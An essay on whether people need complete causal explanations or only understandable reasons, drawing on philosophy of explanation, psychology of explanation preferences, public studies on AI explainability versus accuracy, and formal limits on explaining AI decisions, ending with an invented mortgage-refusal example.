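# Whether people need complete causal explanations, and when understandable reasons are enough

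## What is a complete causal explanation, and how does it differ from giving reasons?

People accept most decisions without learning everything that caused them. A patient can usually decide about a treatment once the doctor explains why she recommends it, even if she leaves out much of the diagnosis. The thesis is that a plain and trustworthy account of the reasons is usually enough, and that the main danger is someone keeping the account plain to hide something.

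A *complete causal explanation* includes everything that contributed to an event or decision, and how it contributed. An *account of reasons* gives the considerations on which a decision rests, in terms the listener can follow. The two seem to be different kinds of thing, and much of the argument over whether people need complete causal explanations depends on how different they are.

### Why a list of causes has no natural end

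Suppose a house burns down. A short circuit in a wall started the fire, the timber around it was dry, there was oxygen in the air, and the owner, who would have smelt the smoke, was away. If any one of these had been different, the house would probably still be standing. But this list of causes is far from complete, because the causes on it had causes of their own. Perhaps the short circuit came from a cable that an electrician stapled too tightly thirty years earlier because he was in a hurry, and his hurry had a cause too. The timber was dry because the summer had been rainless. The owner was at a wedding, which would not have happened if the couple had never met.

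The list of causes also gets longer when we look between the causes already on it. Between the spark and the first flame, the wood heated, charred and gave off gas, and there were other stages between any two of those. The philosopher David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* makes the same points about a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, and the history runs back through the birth of the driver's grandmother. Even a chain traced back as far as it goes can leave out links, such as a swerve, a skid and a touch on the brake that made matters worse, all in the last second. There is also no single right way to count the causes, since the tyre's baldness consists of the baldness of its inner half and that of its outer half, and either may have contributed to the crash.

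People still speak of "the cause" of an event. When a house burns down, a fire investigator names the short circuit, an insurer the owner's absence, and an architect the timber. On Lewis's account they do not contradict one another, since all three causes belong to the fire's causal history and the speakers differ only over which part matters for their purposes. None of them mentions the oxygen, though it is also part of that history. Lewis thought it would be strange, but not false, to call the availability of petrol a cause of the crash, and the same is true of oxygen in the house fire.

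John Stuart Mill had a stricter notion, the "whole cause", which is the sum of all the conditions that together bring an event about. This seems to end the list once the conditions are sufficient, but Lewis objected that too many sets of conditions are sufficient. If the state of the house at noon was enough to bring about the fire, so was its state a minute later, and perhaps the state of the house and its surroundings an hour before. Each is a whole cause by Mill's definition, which gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

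Lewis allowed for a "whole explanation" of an event, the strongest true statement about its causal history, to which one could add nothing true and relevant. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much, let alone convey it, and he noted that some explanatory information might be impossible to express finitely in any language people could use. Everyone therefore stops short of a complete causal explanation, so a person with a fair complaint about a doctor's or a bank's explanation has to say what was left out and why it mattered.

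### Real explanations as fragments

Lewis argues that to explain an event is to provide *some* information about its causal history. An explainer can do this by naming a cause, tracing a chain of causes, describing the general kind of process at work, or saying what the history does not include. For example, the owner of a burnt house learns something about how the fire started from being told "It wasn't arson," even though this doesn't name a cause.

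Very little information can count as an explanation. Lewis discussed the old joke about the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. He argued that even this answer carries some information, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that merchants secretly give a real sleeping drug to every patient who takes it. A statement explains an event if it eliminates at least some of the ways the event might have come about. Most of what doctors tell patients easily meets this low standard.

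In Lewis's view, why-questions never get complete answers, only more or less partial ones, whereas "Professor Plum" can completely answer "Who did it?" Askers have ways of showing which part of the answer they want. If someone asks why this house burned rather than the one next door, the wiring can explain the difference, but the oxygen and the dry summer can't, since both houses had them. The house next door is the *contrast case*, the alternative the asker has in mind. Lewis's example was his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the others.

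Lewis held that more correct information is better than less when other things are equal, but often they are not. On his account, a longer explanation can be worse even when every added sentence is true, because the information may be so extensive or disorderly that the listener cannot find the useful part. An act of explaining can also fail because the information is false or too limited, because the explainer was right only by luck, or because it answers a question the listener was not asking.

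In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), Peter Railton similarly described an "ideal explanatory text" for each thing that one might want to explain. For a chance event in physics, such as the decay of a uranium atom, the text would first use physical theory to derive the law that an undisturbed atom of uranium-238 has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying within a time t, where λ is a constant for that kind of atom. The text would then apply the law to this particular atom and add that the atom did decay.

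Hardly any explanation gives the full ideal text. When someone asks why a Geiger counter is clicking near a rock, "because the rock contains uranium" is a good answer, although the ideal text would also cover radioactivity, the process of decay and the mechanics of Geiger counters. According to Railton, the short answer still explains because it helps a person who has never seen the ideal text to answer some questions about what is in it. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum, depending on how much information they give about the ideal text. Near the bottom is the remark that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed "because it was unstable", which at least rules out a collision with another particle. Textbook treatments lie near the top. Railton admitted that he had no satisfactory account of this kind of "information", and he was not using the mathematical measure from communication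 theory. So although we can often see that one explanation gives more information than another, his theory provides no way to calculate what percentage of the ideal text an explanation covers.

He also showed that a complete explanation can leave people unsatisfied. In his example, a weedkiller cuts a plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one plant survives anyway. The full explanation is that the plant had a 0.05 chance of living and, by chance, it lived. Someone may still want to know why this plant survived while another in exactly the same state died, but no further explanation exists.

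Railton gave laws a central place in the ideal text, while Lewis thought that people could explain a great deal without knowing any laws. But they agree that every explanation people actually give is incomplete, which is the point that matters for decisions. Listeners seem content with this. Miller (2018) surveyed social science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and reported that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause.

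### Reasons, and causes that are not reasons

A decision is an event with a causal history as long as the fire's, but people also make decisions for reasons, which a short circuit does not have. Suppose Anna hoovers her flat at seven in the morning (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, 2016). The flat needs cleaning today, and she will have no time later. Those facts are *normative reasons* because they count in favour of hoovering now, whether or not Anna thinks of them. There may also be normative reasons against it, such as the noise waking a considerate neighbour. Whether Anna ought to hoover depends on how these reasons weigh against each other.

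A *motivating reason* is the consideration the person acted on. Anna may have hoovered because she would have no time later, in which case the same fact both counted in favour of hoovering and motivated her to do it. But if she did it because the noise would annoy a second, inconsiderate neighbour whom she dislikes, that was her motivating reason, whether or not it was a good one.

Other things contributed without being reasons of either kind. Anna had slept badly and drunk two cups of strong coffee, and without the coffee she would have stayed on the sofa. She did not see the coffee as a point in favour of hoovering, so it was a mere cause. We use "because" for both reasons and mere causes, as *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag, 2024) illustrates with two sentences of the same grammatical form. Mary may say that she is going to London because John is there, or, after a lecture on the brain,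 that she is going because certain of her neurons have fired. In the first sentence she gives her reason, while in the second she offers a hypothesis about herself that a stranger with a scanner could have offered just as well.

### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* argues that the reason for which a person acts is a cause of the action. A doctor or a judge who gives reasons for a decision may therefore also be giving some of its causes.

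Suppose Anna believes that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy the unpleasant neighbour, and sees each as a reason to hoover now. Suppose also that she acted only on the first. Either reason would make sense of what she did, so making sense of the action does not distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Davidson's answer was that the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. A reason therefore explains an action only if it was also a cause of it.

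Davidson took a reason to be a wish or other favourable attitude paired with a belief. Anna, for example, wants a clean flat and believes that hoovering now is the way to get one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* points out that such explanations support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Anna would have waited if she had expected a free afternoon, and she would still have hoovered if the unpleasant neighbour had been on holiday. Davidson had to add that the reason must cause the action "in the right way". If spite had made Anna's hand shake so that she switched the hoover on by accident, she would not have hoovered out of spite, even though spite caused the hoover to start.

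Jonathan Dancy and others reject Davidson's view that people's reasons for acting are mental states. One of their arguments is about how people deliberate. When Othello is making up his mind to kill Desdemona, he thinks about what she has done, not about his own beliefs, and if asked for his reason he would talk about her. Dancy's best-known argument relies on what he called the normative constraint, the requirement that it must be possible to act for a good reason. The rain, a fact about the weather, counts in favour of taking an umbrella. If motivating reasons were always mental states, Dancy argued, the reasons why people act could never be among the reasons in favour of acting. In its 2024 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the view that motivating reasons are mental states as a minority one.

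The facts view has trouble explaining actions based on false beliefs. Desdemona was faithful, so there was no fact of her infidelity for Othello to act on. In 2000 Dancy accepted that a falsehood could explain an action, which most philosophers found impossible to believe. He withdrew the claim in 2014 and said instead that what explains the act is that Othello did it *for the reason that* she was unfaithful. Freitag has defended the older view that a person's reason is her belief. He grants that a speaker who says "because John is there" is thinking only about John, but he argues that her words fit the older view because she is expressing a belief, not reporting a fact about what moves her. He doesn't address the normative constraint, so Dancy's strongest argument still needs an answer.

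Much of this disagreement is about what kind of thing a reason is, and one can agree with Dancy about that while keeping the core of Davidson's point. Anna's reason may well be a fact about her afternoon, but her awareness of that fact can still be what got her off the sofa. Anyone who denies that causation plays any role here needs another way to explain the difference between the consideration she acted on and the one she merely had. Saying that she acted "in the light of" the first only restates that difference.

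If Davidson is right, a *faithful* account of reasons, one that states the reasons that produced the decision, is a partial causal explanation. It describes part of the decision's causal history, and it passes Lewis's test because it rules out other histories. If Anna hoovered for lack of time, she did not do it out of spite. Likewise, a doctor who gives her reasons for advising an operation is making a claim about what led to her advice. She could also mention her training or the last patient she lost, so she is choosing how much causal detail to give rather than choosing between causes and reasons.

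If Dancy is right, the consequence still holds in a weaker form. He regards a person's belief as an enabling condition, which must be in place for the reason to explain the act. But the person would not have acted without the belief, and on Lewis's broad notion of a cause, that makes the belief part of the act's causal history. On either view, an account of someone's reasons can be wrong about that history, and it takes evidence to tell whether people's stated reasons are their real ones.

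### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision shows how it came about, while justifying it shows that it was right or permissible, so a completely accurate explanation can leave open whether the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she tells parliament only about obesity, what she says may be true and the tax may be justified, but she has still misled parliament about why she acted. A surgeon misleads her patient in the same way if she recommends a sound operation because the hospital pays her for each one, but mentions only the medical grounds.

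It is easy to find explanations that don't justify an act, such as Othello's, but excuses are a more awkward case. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following J. L. Austin, describes someone who offers an excuse as admitting he did the wrong thing but asking to be blamed less, or not at all. A host who serves his guests a cake he could not have known was poisoned has such an excuse. (Some philosophers go further and hold that he was justified, because they think what a person has reason to do depends on what that person knows.) The excuse rests on the host's ignorance, which is part of how the act came about. The case for the sugar tax does not depend on the minister's motives in that way.

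In *AI and Responsibility*, a paper about who must answer for the harm that AI systems do, Kiener defines answering for one's conduct as giving the reasons that justify it, which he distinguishes from a purely causal explanation in neurological terms. He borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The child's parents can demand an answer. If everyone already knows that the driver was not at fault, Kiener thinks it is enough for him to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. If the parents do not know this, they can ask what precautions he took, and his reply will have to include some of the accident's causal history.

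## Do people ask for complete explanations?

The parents in Williams's case may ask the lorry driver whether he was speeding or looking at his phone. They are unlikely to ask who built the road, although the accident would not have happened without it. Miller's survey of more than 250 publications suggests that people generally pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. An explanation that names only a few causes, chosen to answer a particular question, is a *selected explanation*.

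The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home when a truck hits his car. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, traced the story's causal chain and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People who explain Mr Jones's death mention only a handful of them.

### How people choose which causes to mention

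People choose an explanation partly by looking for a difference between what happened and the contrast case, as Lewis did when he explained his visit to Melbourne. An answer can suit one contrast case and not another. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) give the example of a man who opens a window because he is hot. Being hot explains why he didn't leave the window shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

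The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to name a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. This can make explaining much easier. Suppose a program sorts pictures of insects and spiders, and a user asks why it labelled one picture a beetle rather than a spider. "It has six legs" is enough, without mentioning wings or eyes. But if she asks why it is a beetle *rather than not a beetle*, Lipton thought, the answer would have to include all the causes. When someone just asks "why?", the listener therefore has to guess which alternative the asker has in mind, and Miller reports that people are good at doing this from language and tone.

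An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon provides some support for this. They asked some people to describe a set of robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The describers mentioned significantly more features, while the explainers picked out the features that set the category apart. However, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not all why-questions have a contrast case. In their view, people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer then has to follow an unbroken chain of causes through time. Someone who reads a long book about the origins of a war may be asking a question like this.

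Even when the contrast case is clear, several causes may remain, and people then tend to prefer the abnormal ones. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "because of faulty seals" seemed a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere," even though the seals were only a likely cause and the oxygen was a certain one. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

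Which events people see as abnormal also depends on whose perspective they take. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being relatives of Mr Jones and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Depending on the version of the story, he had either taken an unusual route home or left work early, and people tended to wish he had not. When asked to sympathise with the family of the truck's teenage driver instead, people more often wished the driver had done something differently.

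People also prefer explanations that mention human actions, especially deliberate ones. In one experiment that Miller describes, ice on the road caused a car accident. The water had come from someone who sprayed the road on purpose, from someone who put it there by accident, or from a storm. Participants thought the deliberate act was the best explanation and the storm the worst. Similarly, if a man dies after eating poison and people learn that someone put it in his food, they explain his death by that person's action and not just by the poison.

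For ordinary actions, people usually want to know the goal. "Fred was hungry" explains why he went to a restaurant better than "Fred had money in his pocket." But when an action fails, the missing condition matters more, so we say that Fred didn't get a coffee because he couldn't afford one. If this is right, someone whose loan application fails will care more about which condition she did not meet than about what the bank was trying to achieve.

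These habits are useful, but they can lead people to the wrong cause. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose a patient whose several symptoms could come from one disease or from a combination of diseases. Even when the combination was more probable, many participants chose the single disease, and they switched only when the combination was much more probable. A doctor who offers a single cause may therefore satisfy her patient more than the evidence justifies.

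### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that people explain things to each other, usually in conversation, and that explanations follow the rules of conversation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg roughly summarise four such rules set out by the philosopher Paul Grice: say only what you believe, only as much as is necessary, and only what is relevant, and say it in a suitable manner. The listener already knows about the oxygen, which is another reason to leave it out.

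Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, point out that explaining something a listener already understands may make her wonder whether she understood it after all. They conclude that choosing what not to explain is critical.

In a conversation, the listener can also ask for more. Miller imagines a person questioning a program that labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs. The person asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training examples were spiders. The person then asks why it didn't choose an octopus, which also has eight legs, and learns that the program only classifies arthropods. Each answer is short, but the person gets as much of the causal explanation as she asks for.

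Someone who accepts a short answer from her doctor may still want the rest and expect to be able to ask for it later. A letter that refuses her a loan and names no one to call doesn't give her that chance, even if it contains the same sentence a helpful bank clerk would have started with.

### When people want more detail

The preference for short explanations has limits. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied a program that draws conclusions from reports and background knowledge, such as that a ship is fishing illegally or that there will be fog. The program records every step of its reasoning, and the researchers wrote three rules for shortening that record. One removed repetition and trivial logical steps, another removed the general principles that connected the evidence to the conclusion, and the third removed background knowledge.

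Participants saw a shorter and a longer explanation side by side and rated each on five questions, including whether they understood the prediction and found the explanation satisfying. The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept the answers of 111, after dropping those who wrote nonsense or finished too quickly or too slowly. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, participants rated the longer explanation significantly higher on all five questions, although the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (0.1 instead of the more usual 0.05).

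But people did not want the whole record. The longest version did no better than one without the repetition and trivial steps, and 65 per cent of the participants who compared the two said the longest version contained no extra helpful information. One explanation of a heatwave forecast stated that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which participants found too obvious to include.

In the shorter versions, people most missed the connection between the facts. One participant found an explanation of a fog forecast disjointed because it listed weather conditions but not what they led to. The researchers also tested five people with a defence background, who had similar preferences. One noted that the technical definition of "illegal fishing activities" doesn't require any fish, so the conclusion made little sense without the definition. Five people are too few for firm conclusions. Blom and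 colleagues also measured only which explanations people preferred, not whether the longer ones helped anyone make a better decision.

Other studies found that people often like more detail. Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from several websites, including a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old. Even so, explanations that included more causal mechanisms got higher ratings.

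A study in Miller's own survey fits his general finding least well. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they included. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though some thought such explanations weren't worth the effort. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when they got them. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations correct and complete without overwhelming people.

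This result counts against assuming that one or two causes will always be enough, but it doesn't show that people want complete causal explanations of ordinary events. A small recommendation program has a limited number of features, so someone can list everything that went into a recommendation, which nobody can do for a house fire. The researchers also wanted to help users correct the program's mistakes, and someone repairing a thing needs to know more about it than someone who only uses it.

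### Detail that pleases without helping

People sometimes like irrelevant detail in an explanation. Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave participants descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. The good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also included irrelevant facts about the brain. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, the first of their three experiments involved 81 novices.

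*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience class were also susceptible. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which non-experts again gave higher ratings to explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, but experts thought it made the good explanations worse.

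The effect may not be robust. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that attempts to replicate it, and a similar finding about brain images, had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with what they already believed, and judged the same study harshly when it did not. But there is other evidence that people can find an explanation satisfying without it being good. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, and even ones that merely added an empty label, much like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

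People can also be wrong about how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanism. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

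One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help her. Her limited understanding is enough for playing music, but she would be wrong to think it would let her repair the speaker.

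The illusion may get worse as answers become easier to find. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, advises scientists to treat all explanations as provisional and to use methods that expose the gaps. Patients and loan applicants usually have no such methods, so their feeling of understanding is weak evidence that they actually understand.

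### What people will give up for an explanation

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied whether people still want explanations when a better explanation means more mistakes. Two citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public, met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors listened to expert witnesses, discussed the issue and voted on which of three AI systems an organisation should use. The first was less accurate than a human expert, but people could always trace its reasoning from start to finish. The second was as accurate as an expert, and people could know which factors mattered to its decisions but not how they mattered. The third was more accurate than human experts and gave no explanation.

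The jurors considered the diagnosis of strokes, the matching of donated kidneys to patients, the selection of job applicants, and a criminal justice case that involved predicting who would reoffend. These are the votes that van der Veer and colleagues report for the two juries together:

| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
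| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the jurors wanted the most accurate answer. One group compared a transplant patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but doesn't care what order the balls came out in. Some jurors thought an explanation would matter only if something went wrong. They still expected a doctor to tell patients about the decision and answer their questions.

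The jurors saw more use for explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A rejected job applicant could learn how to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about biased data in these cases and thought explanations would help people notice and challenge unfair decisions. Even so, in recruitment most of them chose the system that revealed only which factors mattered. The system that gave a full trace of its reasoning got the most votes only in criminal justice, where it still fell short of a majority.

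The comparison between medicine and the other fields is not entirely fair. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. Jurors might have voted differently if they had heard from a rejected applicant. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. Real systems may not force people to choose, because, as van der Veer and colleagues note, a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complicated one.

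Larger surveys also suggest that people care about explanations but care more about accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 people read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 out of 5. People thought explanations were most important for decisions about parole and least important for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a human. Representative samples from the United States and Britain gave similar results, with average ratings of about 3.7.

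However, the researchers had told participants that "explainable" meant that someone could explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms. The explanations participants rated as important were therefore close to accounts of reasons, not complete causal explanations.

Nussberger and colleagues then had participants move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned slightly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both in a study of 112 people and in a representative American sample of 1,344. They leaned further towards it when the decision had serious consequences or involved scarce resources such as vaccines, although these differences were tiny in the larger study. People had also rated explanations as most important for these kinds of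 decisions when they didn't have to give up any accuracy.

High stakes alone can't account for how the juries voted, since a criminal justice decision can change someone's life as much as receiving a kidney can. The jurors seem to have considered what the affected person could do with an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues did not include a criminal case in the five decisions people used the slider for, so their results don't show whether the wider public would agree with the jurors. They also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

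People's preferences also vary widely around the average. In a small survey in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), at least 30 per cent of participants preferred a model they could understand even when it was 25 per cent less accurate than the alternative. A policy that suits most people could therefore leave a sizeable minority with less explanation than they want.

### Why being content is not enough

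Even if nearly everyone were content with a short account of the reasons for a decision, that account might not give them what they need, or what the decision-maker owes them. Rozenblit and Keil's participants were content with their understanding of zips until they had to explain how one works. One juror defended the unexplained stroke diagnosis by saying that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached theirs, but patients may not ask because they are frightened or don't know there is anything to ask about. Wanting more detail doesn't prove that people need it either, since irrelevant facts about the brain may please them just as much.

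The conversational rules also assume that the speaker is trying to help. But the speaker decides what is relevant, and her aims may differ from the listener's. Miller notes that an explainer who mainly wants to win someone's trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one.

The listener can correct a poor selection by asking another question, but only if she knows enough to ask it. A patient whose doctor recommends an operation may ask why she should have it rather than do nothing, and get a clear, honest answer. But if no one has told her that tablets might work as well, she will not ask why the doctor prefers the operation to tablets.

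## Is a short explanation always inaccurate?

The patient who never hears about the tablets gets a poor explanation because her doctor chose badly what to tell her. But if a decision is complicated enough, perhaps any explanation short enough to follow must be inaccurate, however honest and careful the explainer is.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues this about *opaque systems*, whose workings are too numerous or too unlike human concepts for people to follow. He mainly means future AI systems far more intelligent than people, and accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is easy to explain.

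### A mortgage decision with a hundred factors

Yampolskiy imagines a lender that decides on mortgages with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. For simplicity, he supposes that it considers only a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender could give a rejected applicant all hundred facts and all the weights, but she would learn very little from them. Or it could name only the one or two most important facts. Yampolskiy calls this short explanation inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed, and the network might have decided differently if it had considered only the top two.

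He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. By the end of the paper, he concludes more broadly that no non-trivial explanation can be both.

Whether a short explanation is inaccurate depends partly on what "accurate" means. Yampolskiy gives the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. Her parents might say that a seed from daddy and an egg from mummy join together in mummy's tummy, or they might say that a stork brings them. The first answer is roughly true, though it leaves out DNA and nearly everything else a biologist knows, while the second is false. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* distinguishes an explanation's completeness from its fidelity to how the system actually works. A lender that names two factors out of a hundred gives an incomplete explanation,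 but it says something false only if it claims or implies that nothing else mattered.

### The counting argument

Yampolskiy also appeals to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. He reasons that a whole number can encode any decision, along with the data and network that produced it. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete network but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Explaining is therefore a kind of compression, and no lossless method can shorten everything.

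That last step can be proved by counting. Computers store files as strings of 0s and 1s. There are 2^n strings of length n, because each of the n places can hold either digit. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. When n is 3, for example, there are eight strings, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter ones: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If every three-digit string had a shorter code, at least two would share one, and nobody could tell which of them the code stood for. So at least one string of every length has no shorter code.

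Most strings can hardly be shortened. A code that shortens a string of n digits by ten or more has at most n − 10 digits. There are only 2^(n−9) − 1 codes that short, which is fewer than one for every 512 strings of length n.

This proves that no method can shorten every possible decision, but it doesn't establish whether a particular mortgage decision can be shortened. Strings with a pattern can be shortened enormously. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which a one-line program can print. A network trained on data from real borrowers probably contains many patterns too, since people who have missed payments are more likely to miss others. But no method can calculate how far every system can be shortened, so it would also be wrong to assume that every system has a short exact description.

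Yampolskiy considers that a system could make only decisions that are easy to explain. He objects that it would then not make the best decisions, which might be unsafe. His objection holds only where the best decision is hard to explain, and van der Veer and colleagues noted that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complicated ones.

The argument also assumes that an explanation must reproduce the whole system. Yampolskiy begins by asking for the information relevant to the decision, but lossless compression keeps everything. A rejected loan applicant does not need to be able to rebuild the lender's network from her rejection letter. On Railton's view, she has an explanation if the letter helps her answer some questions about what the full account would contain.

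One of Yampolskiy's own examples also suggests that a short explanation can be accurate. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is exact, and a good player can follow it. It justifies the move without mentioning the program's weights or showing how the program found the move. Yampolskiy replies that other decisions may need proofs too long for anyone to follow, which is a fair point but doesn't apply to every decision.

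### Newer versions of the argument

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler system that stands in for the original, and measures a system's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. He proves that an explanation much simpler than the original must give a different answer for at least one input. If the two always agreed, the same short program would reproduce both, so the original would be just as simple.

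However, the disagreement may concern someone else's application. For example, the rule "refuse anyone with three missed payments and less than two years of credit history" might match the lender's system for this applicant and everyone like her, and differ from it only for a retired shipowner. Rao also shows that simple systems have equally simple exact explanations. He claims that explanations covering only cases close to a given one can be far simpler than explanations of the whole system. This is plausible, but his proof lets the explanation look up the right answer for each small group of cases without counting the space needed to store those answers.

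Suzuki and Wang prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and a "completely faithful" explanation. By the last they mean one from which someone could calculate how likely the system is to give each possible output. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

−log Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Here x is the input and y is the correct output. Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives to y, so the first term is small when the system performs well. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more digits to pick out y. The explanation and those digits together amount to a program that turns x into y, so their combined length can't be less than C(y|x).

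If a system writes essays or draws pictures, C(y|x) may be very large, and then a completely faithful explanation will be very long. But a mortgage decision is a "yes" or a "no", and a program that prints one word is short, so the inequality puts almost no limit on how short an explanation of the decision can be. If the system always refuses a certain application, "it refuses this application" is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, though it gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

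Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. To do this, an explainer has to know which parts matter.

### Two refusals with the same letter

In an invented example, a lender scores each applicant on a hundred factors and accepts anyone who scores 600 or more. A typical accepted applicant scores 620, and one rejected applicant scores 588. Compared with the typical accepted applicant, she loses 20 points for missed payments, 9 for a short credit history, and 3 for the other 98 factors combined.

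Those 3 points could come about in different ways. In version A, none of the 98 factors changes her score by more than a point. In version B, she loses 15 points for her postcode and gains 12 from small advantages spread over the other 97 factors.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical accepted applicant | 620 | 620 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −20 |
| Short credit history | −9 | −9 |
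| Postcode | included in the next row | −15 |
| All remaining factors | −3 | +12 |
| **Her score** | **588 (refused)** | **588 (refused)** |
| Without the missed payments | 608 (accepted) | 608 (accepted) |
| Without the short history | 597 (refused) | 597 (refused) |
| Without the postcode penalty | 587 to 589 (refused) | 603 (accepted) |

In both versions, the lender writes that it refused her because of missed payments and a short credit history. In version A, this is a fair explanation. The 98 factors the letter omits also contributed, as Yampolskiy would point out, but none of them would have changed the decision on its own. The lender could improve the letter by adding that the missed payments mattered more, since removing the short history alone would not have reversed the refusal.

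In version B, the same letter leaves out a decisive factor. The applicant would have got the loan if the lender had ignored her postcode, and she has no way of knowing this. Every word of the letter is still true. She can even use it, because she would have been accepted without the missed payments. But she can't object to the use of her postcode if she doesn't know about it. (The ethics of leaving it out, and the law on credit refusals, are separate matters. The explanation would be a bad one even if the lender had made an honest mistake.)

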